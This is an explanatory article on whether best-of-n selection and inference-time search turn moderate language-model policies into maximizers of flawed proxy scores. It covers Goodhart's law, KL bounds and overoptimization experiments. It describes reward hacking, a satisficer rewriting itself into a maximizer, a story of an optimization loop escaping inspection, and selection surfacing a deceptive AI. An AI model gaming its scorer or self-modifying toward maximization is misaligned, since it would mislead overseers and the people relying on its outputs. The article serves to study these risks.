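# Best-of-n selection and search at inference: whether they turn moderate AI policies into maximizers

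## Policies, scorers and the argument that selection brings maximization back

A language model can answer the same request differently each time. Given some text, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Researchers use the word "policy" for a trained model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs given an input. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, and it also applies to a chess program's distribution over moves.

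Whoever runs a policy can draw several outputs and keep the best one. This selection happens at inference, when a trained model is being used, and leaves the model unchanged. Some writers on AI safety think it could make a model that never pushes any objective to an extreme part of a system that does.

### A sales email and a click predictor

Suppose a shop asks a model for an email announcing a sale on winter boots. The policy is the model's probability distribution over the emails it might write in response. Most of the probability is on ordinary emails, such as one offering twenty per cent off boots until Sunday, but a little is on odd ones. Suppose one draft in a thousand has the subject line "Problem with your order", which has nothing to do with boots but will make a worried customer open the email.

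Nobody at the shop has time to read a thousand drafts, so the shop uses a second program, trained on past mailings, to predict what share of recipients will click. That program is a scorer, which is anything that rates outputs so that someone can choose among them. A reward model is a scorer trained to predict which of two outputs people would prefer, and a verifier is a scorer that checks whether an answer, or a step towards it, is correct. A suite of software tests or a person can also be a scorer.

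The predicted click rate is the email's proxy score. The email's true value is how well it meets the standard the scorer approximates, which for the shop means boots sold and customers who still open its mail next month. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the difference between the two the proxy gap and writes it as Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y), where x is the request, y the output, r\* the true value and r̃ the proxy score. The gap is large and negative for "Problem with your order" because its proxy score is far above its true value.

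How the shop uses the scores matters as much as how good the scores are. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough, while a maximizer picks the option that scores highest on its objective, however unusual that option is. Suppose the shop sets its bar at a predicted click rate of 5 per cent, and 300 of 1,000 drafts clear it, including a deceptive draft that has the top score. A satisficer that takes drafts in random order and sends the first to clear the bar will send the deceptive email about once in 300 mailings. With the same drafts and the same scorer, a maximizer choosing from all 1,000 will send it every time.

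### Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law, which comes from economics and is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." OpenAI's post *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains why AI developers keep running into it. They want to optimize how helpful or accurate a response is, but a person has to check that carefully, which is expensive. So they train a reward model on people's preferences and optimize its predictions instead.

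A score can look sound until someone uses it to select outputs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy case with three possible outputs. The model produces each of the first two 49 per cent of the time and the third 2 per cent of the time, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward gives acceptability a weight of 0.6 and a spurious feature a weight of 0.4. The third output has so much of the spurious feature that it earns the highest reward, even though it is the least acceptable. Anyone who tested this reward on ordinary outputs would mostly be comparing the first two, would see the better one score higher, and would conclude that the reward works, although it works only on ordinary outputs.

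David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split the law into four variants, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the email example, click predictions contain noise, so the draft with the top prediction probably owes some of its rank to luck (regressional). The predictor learned from normal mailings, and the patterns it found may not hold for an email in capitals about a missing parcel (extremal). Past emails that mentioned gifts may have drawn clicks because the shop sent them in December, in which case mentioning gifts in March will achieve nothing (causal). A copywriter with access to the predictor could also write to fool it (adversarial). Only the adversarial variant requires bad intentions. *A Vocabulary* likewise concludes from the earlier literature that the gap is a property of the proxy and widens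 with optimization pressure, whatever the optimizer intends. Two systems with the same evaluator can therefore differ in risk because one searches harder against it.

A maximizer of an imperfect score worries people more than a satisficer does. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an example in an abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New paper*. Her example is a system tasked with winning money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it crashes the market in the process. Because the objective doesn't rule out a crash, a maximizer has no reason to avoid one. A system that looks for good strategies rather than the very best is less likely to reach such a plan, but it gives up some of the benefit.

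*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, unless the specification of a proxy reward contains an astronomical number of bits, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the proxy's expected value will bring about catastrophe. The theorem depends heavily on the agent being sufficiently capable. The paper pairs it with a result it calls Goldilocks' Law, that under suitable conditions there is an imperfect proxy that yields better results than people get today if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough. On this account, the harm comes from the amount of optimization, and a smaller amount can be useful.

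*Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a forum post, points out that a satisficer able to rewrite itself could easily reach its target by turning itself into a maximizer. Some readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no incentive to do so. The argument about selection does not depend on who is right, because in that argument the developer adds the maximizing step and the AI does not need to modify itself.

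### The argument in five steps

Here, a policy is moderate if it puts nearly all its probability on ordinary outputs and very little on extreme ones, whatever the reason.

1. Trained policies are moderate.
2. Deployments add sampling and selection on top of the policy.
3. Selection favours the output with the highest proxy score.
4. The combined system therefore behaves as a maximizer of the proxy score.
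5. So moderation in the policy protects little.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, another forum post, comes close to this when it discusses models that imitate people. It argues that a single sample from a model of what good people do is about as safe and as capable as a random good person. Taking many samples and keeping the best gives a less typical result, which makes it both more powerful and more dangerous. The post's example is a request for the work of a brilliant biologist. With enough samples, the model might play a biologist better than any now alive, or a deceptive AI pretending to be one.

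Each step makes a claim that someone could check, and they are not equally secure.

The argument that trained policies are moderate rests on how they are produced. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, distinguishes systems that compute the best response afresh in each situation (direct optimization) from systems that learn during training which responses suit which situations and then generalize (amortized optimization). Most current machine learning is amortized, and the post predicts that such systems will stay near their previous behaviour, though it leaves open that a network might learn to run a search internally. Ordinary training can also undermine the premise. In the three-output example above, reinforcement learning against the flawed reward moves probability towards the rare third output, so a developer can remove a policy's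 moderation before anyone selects among its outputs. Testing the premise would require measuring the tail of the policy's outputs, since an average over typical drafts would reveal almost nothing about it. For the boot email, that means drawing a very large number of single drafts on requests that customers really send, both before and after any training against a scorer, and counting how many are extreme.

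Whether deployments add selection is an empirical question about products. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes best-of-n, the simplest selection method, as widely used. OpenAI applied it with 64 samples in WebGPT, a research system that browsed the web to answer questions. But a technique that is common in research may still be rare in everyday products. Answering the question requires knowing how many candidates a product generates per request, what scores them, and whether it discards the rest. Selection by users would also count, since someone who presses "regenerate" six times and sends the email they like best has done best-of-7 by hand.

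Any rule that returns the top scorer favours high scores by construction, so experiments need to measure how much it favours them and what else changes along with the score. The usual measure of selection pressure is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the distribution of selected outputs has moved from the policy's own. An alternative is the largest factor by which the procedure can multiply an output's probability. Neither measures whether the selected emails are any better. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) states the problem as one of improving a policy's responses with an imperfect reward model. Because the reward model is imperfect, an experimenter would have to judge true value separately, for instance by recording purchases and unsubscriptions, and track both true value and the score as selection increases. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking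 in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term hacking threshold for the point past which further optimization of the proxy lowers the true reward. The regime beyond it is overoptimization.

### From selecting to maximizing

The argument depends most on its fourth step. Part of that step's appeal comes from a sound point about engineering, which *Aligned foundation models don’t imply aligned systems* makes at length. A model on its own only maps an input to an output. People put it in a loop, connect it to tools and the internet, and let it act, and the resulting system need not share the model's good properties.

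One commenter on that post offered a gym chain as a comparison. The chain earns about half its revenue from members who pay but no longer come, and anyone who wants to cancel has to get through a confusing phone menu. The commenter doubts that an executive designed the menu to be confusing. More likely, the company tried many small changes and kept whatever reduced cancellations. The post's author disagreed, replying that managers are quite capable of thinking up such things on purpose. Both can be true of real companies, but the argument requires only that trial and selection can produce a manipulative result that no one aimed at.

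*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* takes the idea much further in a story. Its language model has no wants, no memory between calls and no ability to plan for longer than a few seconds. A user asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips, and then for a better way. The model replies with a short script that prompts the model for ideas and runs code for each one. In one version of what happens next, the user runs the script, and the loop grows into a mass of programs that test and discard one another to get more paperclips, while the model stays no smarter than before. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence, but it places the optimization outside the model, where inspecting the model would miss it.

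None of this shows that a system that selects is a maximizer, though. A maximizer of clicks would consider every possible email. A shop that draws twenty drafts and sends the top scorer considers only those twenty, all from the same moderate policy, and "Problem with your order" will seldom be among them. How close the system comes to a maximizer depends on how many outputs it examines and on the policy's support, meaning the outputs likely enough to turn up in a feasible number of samples. One test would be to search directly for the text that the click predictor rates highest, whether or not the model would write it, and then measure how much of the gap to that score the combined system closes as the number of drafts rises. If the system's score levels off far below that one, it would be wrong to call the system a maximizer.

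The conclusion that moderation protects little depends on what the moderate policy is compared with. A reader of *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raised the same issue about the quantilizer, a milder selection rule that picks at random from the top slice of a trusted distribution. The reader said it was meant to be safer than a system with no trusted distribution, not safer than the model alone. A fair test would keep the scorer and the number of drafts fixed and compare a moderate policy with one already trained hard towards clicks. If the resulting emails were equally bad, moderation would have provided no protection. Those who reply to the argument mostly deny that the emails would be equally bad.

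### Ways of adding selection

"Selection" has so far meant choosing among finished drafts, but developers have several other ways to get more out of a policy at inference.

- Best-of-n draws n outputs from the policy, scores each and returns the one with the highest score.
- Step-by-step search scores partial answers while the model is still producing them and continues only from the promising ones.
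- A retry loop runs the model again and again until an output passes some check, and then stops.
- Tree search, familiar from chess and Go programs, looks ahead through possible moves and replies and spends most of its effort on the branches that look best.
- Longer reasoning has the model write out intermediate steps, which may include weighing alternatives and correcting mistakes, before it commits to an answer.

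These methods differ a good deal in how strongly they optimize. A retry loop stops at the first output that passes its check, so with an easy check it acts more like the satisficing shop than the maximizing one. Tree search can keep going deeper as long as it gets more computation, whereas the optimization pressure from best-of-n grows only slowly with n.

These methods also differ in whether they use an outside scorer. Best-of-n requires one, a retry loop needs at least a pass/fail check, and longer reasoning needs neither. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* suggests that prompting a model to reason in steps draws out a very basic form of direct optimization. If so, any standard the model applies to its own drafts is inside the same network that wrote them. In the boot email example, a researcher would have no click predictor to inspect and would first have to find out what,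 if anything, the model was selecting for.

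## How strongly best-of-n selects

Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring of n outputs that the policy produces independently for the same request. If n is 1, the user gets the policy's own output. The policy and the scorer stay fixed, so basic probability theory gives the exact distribution of the returned output.

### Where the winner ranks

Best-of-n uses scores only to rank drafts. If the click predictor doubled all its predictions, the shop would still send the same boot email. A useful replacement for a draft's score is therefore its score quantile u, the share of the policy's outputs that score lower. An email with u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of the emails the model would write for that request.

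Suppose for now that no two outputs have the same score. A single draft is equally likely to land at any quantile, so it lands below a given u with probability u. The best of n drafts lands below u only if all n of them do, which happens with probability u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile:

density = n·u^(n−1)

For n = 1 the density is flat, and as n grows it concentrates near u = 1. With 64 samples, the number OpenAI used for WebGPT, the winner falls below the 99th percentile with probability 0.99^64, or about 0.53, so nearly half the winners come from the top 1 per cent of the policy's outputs. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whether or Where?* that the usual evaluations of reward models can miss flaws in this range. These evaluations average over ordinary outputs, so a flaw confined to the top 1 per cent hardly changes the score, yet it can affect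 nearly half of what best-of-64 returns.

The winner's average quantile is n/(n+1). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the same fraction is a ceiling on the win rate, which is how often the scorer prefers the best-of-n output to a fresh output from the policy. The fresh output and the n drafts all come from the same policy, so the fresh output is the best of the n + 1 with probability 1/(n+1), and otherwise best-of-n wins. The ceiling is two-thirds for two drafts and 94 per cent for sixteen, so by this measure most of the gain comes from the first few drafts.

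Real outputs are separate texts, each with its own probability, and Beirami and colleagues give the chance that best-of-n returns a particular one as F^n − G^n. F is the probability that a random output from the policy scores no higher than this one, and G is the probability that a random output scores strictly lower. One of their toy models has three possible outputs, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from least to most preferred. With four drafts, the worst output has a 0.3^4, or 0.8 per cent, chance of being returned. The middle one has a 0.9^4 − 0.3^4, or 64.8 per cent, chance, and the best has the remaining 34.4 per cent, about 3.4 times its original probability.

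### No output becomes more than n times as likely

That factor of 3.4 could not have exceeded 4, the number of draws. If the policy produces an output with probability p, the chance of drawing it at least once in n draws is at most n·p. Best-of-n can only return an output that was drawn, so the chance of returning it is also at most n·p. The density gives the same limit, because n·u^(n−1) never exceeds n and equals n only at u = 1.

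Best-of-n raises expected harm at most n-fold, provided that no output has negative harm. This is because the harm from the returned draft can't exceed the total harm in all n drafts, which is on average n times the harm in one. Suppose the deceptive email, "Problem with your order", costs the shop £500 in lost customers and makes up one draft in a thousand, and every other email is harmless. Sending a single unselected draft then has an expected cost of 50p. Best-of-20 can raise that to at most £10, and raises it to £9.91 if the click predictor always ranks the deceptive email first.

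The bound holds for any scorer, even one built to seek out harmful drafts. Moderation in the policy also carries through to the combined system. If the policy becomes ten times less likely to write the deceptive email, the bound on how often best-of-n sends it also falls tenfold, and best-of-n can never send an email that the policy would never write. Quantilizers, the milder selection rule mentioned earlier, come with the same kind of guarantee. But the bound covers only a single selection, and the factors of n can multiply when a system selects again at every step. The bound is also uninformative once n·p passes 1, because no probability can exceed 1.

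Most outputs become rarer under best-of-n, including many that score well. With n = 16, every output below the 83rd percentile becomes less likely. The probability of an output at the 99th percentile peaks at about n = 100, where it is 37 times as likely as under the policy. By n = 1,000 it is 23 times less likely than under the policy, because the drafts nearly always include one that scores higher. So as n grows, the risk from a bad email that scores moderately well rises and then falls, while the risk from one that the scorer ranks above everything else keeps rising.

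### KL divergence and the usual formula

The n-fold bound describes the worst case for a single output, while KL divergence averages over all outputs. It is calculated by dividing each output's probability under best-of-n by its probability under the policy, taking the natural logarithm, and averaging the logarithms, weighted by how often best-of-n returns each output. The unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to an increase by a factor of e, about 2.7.

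In an example from OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law, someone keeps sampling until an output falls in a chosen set, and the divergence is the negative logarithm of that set's probability. Sampling until a draft falls in the top 1 per cent therefore gives a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

For best-of-n, an output at quantile u has its probability multiplied by n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that factor, log n + (n−1)·log u, over the winners. The average of log u over the winners is −1/n, which gives

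KL = log n − (n−1)/n

The divergence would be log n if every returned output had become n times as likely. The subtracted term, which is always less than one nat, accounts for returned outputs that score below the very top and so gain less than a factor of n.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. In their example, a policy produces one of two outputs with equal probability, and the scorer prefers one of them. Best-of-n returns the preferred output with probability 1 − 1/2^n. Since that output's probability can at most double, the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but at n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9. The formula keeps rising with n, even though further drafts change nothing once the preferred output has turned up.

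Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives the conditions for the formula to be exact: every output must have a distinct score, there must be infinitely many outputs, and the distribution of scores must be continuous and strictly increasing. A language model that writes texts of limited length has only finitely many outputs, so the formula is always too high. The error is often negligible. Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most 2n(n−1)δ if no single output has probability above δ. For a long email whose likeliest exact wording has a probability of one in a billion, that comes to 0.002 nats at n = 1,000. For short answers the error can be large. When Beirami and colleagues asked a small Google model for the capital of France, the formula was already well off at n of about 20.

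The correction makes best-of-n look better in published comparisons. Plotting improvement against the formula overstates how much best-of-n diverges, so the true trade-off between improvement and divergence is at least as good as the plotted one.

### How much selection n buys

The table applies these formulas at four values of n. The two largest come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which fitted curves to data up to n = 1,000 and then tested them in an experiment with n up to 60,000.

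| Drafts (n) | KL divergence by the formula (nats) | Expected top score if scores are normal (standard deviations above the mean) | Chance of returning an output with base probability 1 in 10,000 that the scorer always ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.16% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 9.5% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.3 | 99.8% |

Best-of-n looks weak in the KL and top-score columns. Going from 1,000 drafts to 60,000 takes sixty times as much computation and adds about four nats of KL and one standard deviation to the top score. Another standard deviation would take roughly ten million drafts. KL grows only with the logarithm of n, and the expected top score grows more slowly still, roughly as the square root of that logarithm.

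At the same KL divergence, no method could do much better than best-of-n unless the score distribution has fatter tails than a normal distribution, which would allow larger gains. Mroueh shows that without fatter tails, the average score can rise by at most √(2σ²·KL), where σ is the standard deviation if the scores are normal. For the last three rows, this limit is 1.9, 3.4 and 4.5 standard deviations, and best-of-n comes close to it each time.

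Treating scores as normal is a simplification, but it has some experimental support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model answers as independent normal draws and derive the same square-root ceiling on true reward. Their model adds another limit that depends on how many human comparisons the reward model was trained on. In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model replaced human judges, and much smaller reward models were trained on its choices. The predicted curve fitted the results with an R² of 97 to 99 per cent, both for best-of-n and for reweighting the policy directly. The fit supports the overall shape of the curve, but it is little evidence about any single freak output.

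The last column of the table is about a freak output. The chance of returning it is 1 − (1−p)^n, where p is its probability under the policy. If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance passes one half at about 6,900 drafts and reaches 95 per cent at about 30,000. The deceptive boot email, at 1 in 1,000, reaches the same levels with a tenth as many drafts. Best-of-n returns it 2 per cent of the time with 20 drafts and 63 per cent with 1,000. Once n far exceeds 1/p, best-of-n behaves like a maximizer for that output, however moderate the policy was.

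The score can grow slowly while the rare output becomes nearly certain because KL divergence is logarithmic. Making a one-in-10,000 output certain multiplies its probability by 10,000, and log 10,000 is only 9.2 nats. In that scenario, the true divergence at n = 60,000 is about 9.2 nats, below the formula's 10.0, because most of the extra drafts come after the output has already appeared.

A trial with few drafts therefore can't rule out problems with many. Gui and colleagues prove that if two scorers behave alike except on the top fraction δ of outputs, the average true value of what they select differs by at most n·δ of the full range of values. If a flaw affects only the top 1 in 10,000 outputs, a trial at n = 16 could show a difference of at most 0.16 per cent of the range. They advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of samples drawn.

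### Why equal KL does not mean equal optimization

Developers also optimize against reward models with reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself. The algorithm repeatedly generates outputs, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Since this also moves the policy away from its starting point, KL divergence looks like a natural common scale for the two methods.

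Gao and colleagues used KL divergence from the original policy to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning. They took language models that had learned from human demonstrations and optimized them against reward models of various sizes. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same change in score, and a larger one before overoptimization set in. They explain that best-of-n searches close to the original policy, so its divergence grows roughly with log n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from where the previous step ended, and with no penalty for drifting, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

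Some of that drift has nothing to do with the score. Suppose training on clicks also gives the model a habit of writing "whilst" for "while", which doesn't affect the click predictor's score. The habit still changes the probabilities of many emails, which adds to the divergence. Best-of-n can't make such a habit more common unless it happens to correlate with high scores.

The objective of reinforcement learning does not itself require this waste. For a given KL budget, the policy with the highest expected score multiplies each output's original probability by exp(β × score), for some constant β, and rescales the results to sum to one. Best-of-n multiplies by n·u^(n−1), or n·exp((n−1)·log u), so the two rules coincide when the score is a linear function of log u. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that, for a single output with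 continuous scores, this is the only case in which they match exactly. It also shows that the divergence between the two per token shrinks to zero as outputs get longer. That result assumes a simplified language model, a score that is a sum of local terms, and an n that grows exponentially with the length of the output.

If best-of-n comes close to the ideal that reinforcement learning is meant to reach, the extra divergence Gao and colleagues saw probably came from the path their training took. Their results give some support for this. Most of their reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, and when they added one, the model reached a higher proxy score for the same divergence. They also used mostly default training settings and caution that other settings might show different trends. The gap may therefore be a different size in a modern training run.

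KL can also mislead in the opposite direction. A trained policy could give 1 per cent of its probability to an output that originally had a chance of one in a billion, and leave the rest in the original proportions. That output would be ten million times as likely, yet the divergence would be only 0.15 nats. Best-of-2 has a divergence of up to 0.19 nats and can at most double any output's probability. A cap on KL therefore doesn't give the same protection as a cap on n. *Catastrophic Goodhart* makes a related point about training with a KL penalty. It shows that when a reward model's errors have heavy tails, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

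Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare how much different algorithms optimize. They suggest the proxy score as a possible alternative, since reinforcement learning and best-of-n both optimize it directly. The two methods looked much more alike on that scale, though still not the same. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same true score, as judged by the larger reward model that stood in for people, but its true score later reached a higher peak.

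## What happens to answer quality as n grows

A rising proxy score doesn't show that the answers have improved, so experiments on best-of-n need a measure of quality that wasn't used to select the answers. The earliest experiments used human judges, and later ones used a larger reward model or a physics simulator, which can evaluate far more outputs but may have flaws of its own.

### Early tests with human judges

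In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had a 1.3-billion-parameter model write up to 2,048 summaries of a Reddit post, then kept the one a scorer rated highest. Paid labellers compared the chosen summaries with ones written by the people who wrote the posts. The scorers tested were ROUGE, a standard formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, and reward models trained on people's comparisons.

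With ROUGE as the scorer, quality peaked at a smaller n and a much lower level than with any of the reward models. Even before selection, ROUGE matched labellers' preferences on only about 57 per cent of pairs of ordinary summaries. On summaries from a model trained with human feedback, the match fell to about 50 per cent, no better than chance.

Stiennon and colleagues also trained policies by reinforcement learning against their reward models. At the same average reward, labellers found these policies' summaries about as good as the best-of-n ones, although the trained policies had moved further from the original policy in KL divergence. When the researchers optimized policies much harder against an earlier reward model, summary quality rose and then fell, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

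OpenAI's WebGPT (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) was the best-known early success of best-of-n. The team trained a model on about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with a browser, and a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons between answers. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68 per cent of the time, and to the human demonstrators' answers 56 per cent of the time. A model that only imitates its demonstrators would not be expected to beat them more than half the time, so selection probably took the system beyond imitation.

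By the n/(n+1) rule, the reward model scores the best of 64 answers above a fresh one 98 per cent of the time, compared with the 68 per cent for human judges. Some of this gap comes from error in the reward model, and some from disagreement among people. In the summarization study, two labellers comparing ordinary summaries agreed only about 69 per cent of the time, so even answers chosen by a perfect scorer would have won far fewer than 98 per cent of human comparisons.

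Even so, selection improved answers much more than doubling the number of demonstrations did. On the reward model's scale, the 68 per cent preference corresponds to about 0.75 points, while doubling the demonstrations added about 0.13. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model won only 58 per cent of comparisons with the original model, and combining it with best-of-n added little to best-of-n alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have been more robust to best-of-n than to reinforcement learning because most of its training data came from unselected and best-of-n answers. They also warn that their procedure rewards a model for choosing references that labellers find convincing, even if those references don't fairly reflect the evidence. Because human approval is itself a proxy, experiments that measure only approval can't detect this problem.

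### A curve that rises and then falls

Human judgements are expensive, which limits how many values of n researchers can test. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy generated the answers, up to 60,000 for each request in the largest run. A proxy selected the answer it scored highest, and the gold model then scored that answer. Because the proxies were trained on the gold model's labels, its score could stand for true value.

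The winners' proxy score kept rising with n. Their gold score rose at first, then levelled off and, for the weaker proxies, fell. This formula describes the average gold score:

R = d(α − βd)

R is the gain in gold score over a single draft, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between best-of-n and the policy. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. A larger α makes quality rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it start to fall sooner.

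Multiplied out, the formula is R = αd − βd². Its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain peaks at α²/(4β). Anything past that point is overoptimization. At twice that distance, d = α/β, the gain is back to zero, and beyond it the selected answers are worse on average than a single unselected draft.

Answer quality rises over few drafts and falls over very many, because KL divergence grows slowly with n. The table illustrates this for three hypothetical positions of the peak.

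| If quality peaks at n = | About three-quarters of the peak gain arrives by n = | The whole gain has gone by about n = |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 4,200 |
| 64 | 5 | 890,000 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 50 billion |

If the formula holds, a developer loses little quality by stopping at a dozen drafts or by generating several times more drafts than the peak number. For example, if a shop chooses emails with a click predictor and quality peaks at 64 drafts, it would still keep most of the gain at 1,000. But the formula describes average quality over many requests, and that average can stay high even if one request in a thousand produces a deceptive email.

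Gao and colleagues chose the formula before the 60,000-draft run, and it predicted that run's result well. This is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. However, going from 1,000 to 60,000 drafts increases d by only 30 per cent, from 2.4 to 3.2, so the formula was extrapolated less far than the number of drafts suggests. The researchers could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which is a practical limitation because the proxy score is often all that a developer can see.

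As n grows, answer quality changes much less regularly on individual requests than it does on average. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 drafts, a small proxy picked the correct answer, "A sponge". With 100 to 1,000 drafts, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. With 30,000 drafts, it picked an answer about a pothole, which had the highest proxy score of all.

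The gold model also scored the pothole higher than the sponge, 0.55 to 0.48. "Gold" only means that the experiment uses this model's scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, so it can understate how much selection harms quality by human standards.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and β fell as the count grew. The peak is at a KL divergence of α²/(4β²), so halving β while α stays the same quadruples the KL divergence at the peak, which takes a vastly larger n to reach. A modest improvement in a scorer can therefore raise the n at which quality starts to fall from a practical number of drafts to an impractical one.

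More training data also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy exploited the proxy's flaws about as much as a smaller one. They compared their usual policy with one of 6 billion parameters, using the same proxy, because a more capable policy might exploit a flawed scorer more effectively. The larger policy started from better answers and gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy score and gold score was almost the same. They tried only two sizes, and neither policy was capable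 of deliberately manipulating a scorer. They expect that their formulas may break down for systems that can do so.

### How much selection a scorer's data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule linking the amount of training data to the constants in their formula. Aouad and colleagues looked for one in 2026, starting from their model of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution.

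In that model, σ is the standard deviation of the true values, M is the number of comparisons in the scorer's training data, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to any given request. The researchers prove that selection with KL divergence K can raise the average true value by at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The K part is the square-root limit from the previous section. The other part comes from the number of answers the data cover. Each comparison involves two answers, so M comparisons cover at most 2M, of which about 2pM are relevant to the request. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those is no better than choosing at random. However many drafts the policy writes, the scorer can do no more than identify the best of the roughly 2pM relevant answers in its data.

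Suppose the shop has 10,000 comparisons between past emails, and a tenth of possible emails would suit a boot sale. The data then cover at most about 2,000 relevant emails, and the ceiling on the gain is 3.9 standard deviations. Best-of-n reaches the KL divergence that matches this ceiling at about 5,400 drafts. More drafts can't raise the ceiling, but they can increase the chance of selecting a draft that the scorer overrates. Doubling the comparisons would let the shop make use of about twice as many drafts, but would raise the ceiling by only 4 per cent.

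These figures illustrate the rule and are not a basis for choosing a limit on n. A real reward model generalizes from one answer to similar ones, and the theoretical model represents this only through p, which nobody has measured. The data may also support less selection than the ceiling suggests, because the paper's matching guarantee relies on comparing every pair within a small group of answers, so M comparisons rank only about √(2M) answers.

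To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by their 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then used each proxy to select among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests, and recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any n. This peak grew roughly as the square root of log M, as the rule predicts.

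The data rule out some alternatives much more firmly than others. For the smallest proxy, the predicted square-root form fitted with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.571 for growth in proportion to M and 0.803 for growth with √M. Plain log M fitted almost as well as the predicted form, at 0.990. For the two larger proxies trained on clean labels, the predicted form was significantly better than log M at prediction. Noisy labels, which reversed about a third of the comparisons, lowered the fits to around 0.95 or 0.96 but did not change the overall pattern.

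Both forms imply steeply diminishing returns. If every answer in the data were relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the theoretical ceiling by about 37 per cent, and another tenfold increase would add about 8 per cent. A developer who generates more drafts as computation gets cheaper, without adding to the scorer's training data, will soon have more drafts than the scorer can reliably judge. The formula gives the best result available but does not describe what happens when a developer generates too many drafts. The rising and falling curve is a better guide to that, and finding its peak requires a judge other than the scorer.

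### Robots with a faulty simulator

A score can also be wrong when it wasn't trained on preferences. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*, studied a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. At each decision, the policy proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements. A verifier simulates the next five control steps of each sequence and scores it, giving equal weight to safety and progress. The arm carries out the highest-scoring sequence and the process repeats, so one episode can involve 40 selections.

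The researchers added errors only to the verifier's simulation. In one version, the predicted positions of objects had random noise of 10 centimetres. In two others, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. They ran 60 task cases ten times each and counted how often the robot finished the task without breaking a safety constraint.

Sampling more candidates helped slightly on average, even with a faulty verifier. Averaged over the three kinds of error, raising n from 1 to 75 increased safe completion from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent and reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 10.3 to 9.1 per cent. With an error-free verifier, safe completion reached 49.8 per cent and violations fell to 4.5 per cent. Selection with faulty verifiers therefore achieved about half the possible improvement in safe completion but only a fifth of the possible reduction in violations.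 The gain in safe completion could be due to chance, so the safest conclusion is that selection did no harm on average.

Some tasks went sharply the other way:

- With noisy object positions, the robot safely handed over a soda can in five of ten episodes at n = 5 and in one of ten at n = 75.
- With an arm that responded too weakly in simulation, violations while placing a banana rose from four episodes in ten at n = 5 to eight at n = 50.
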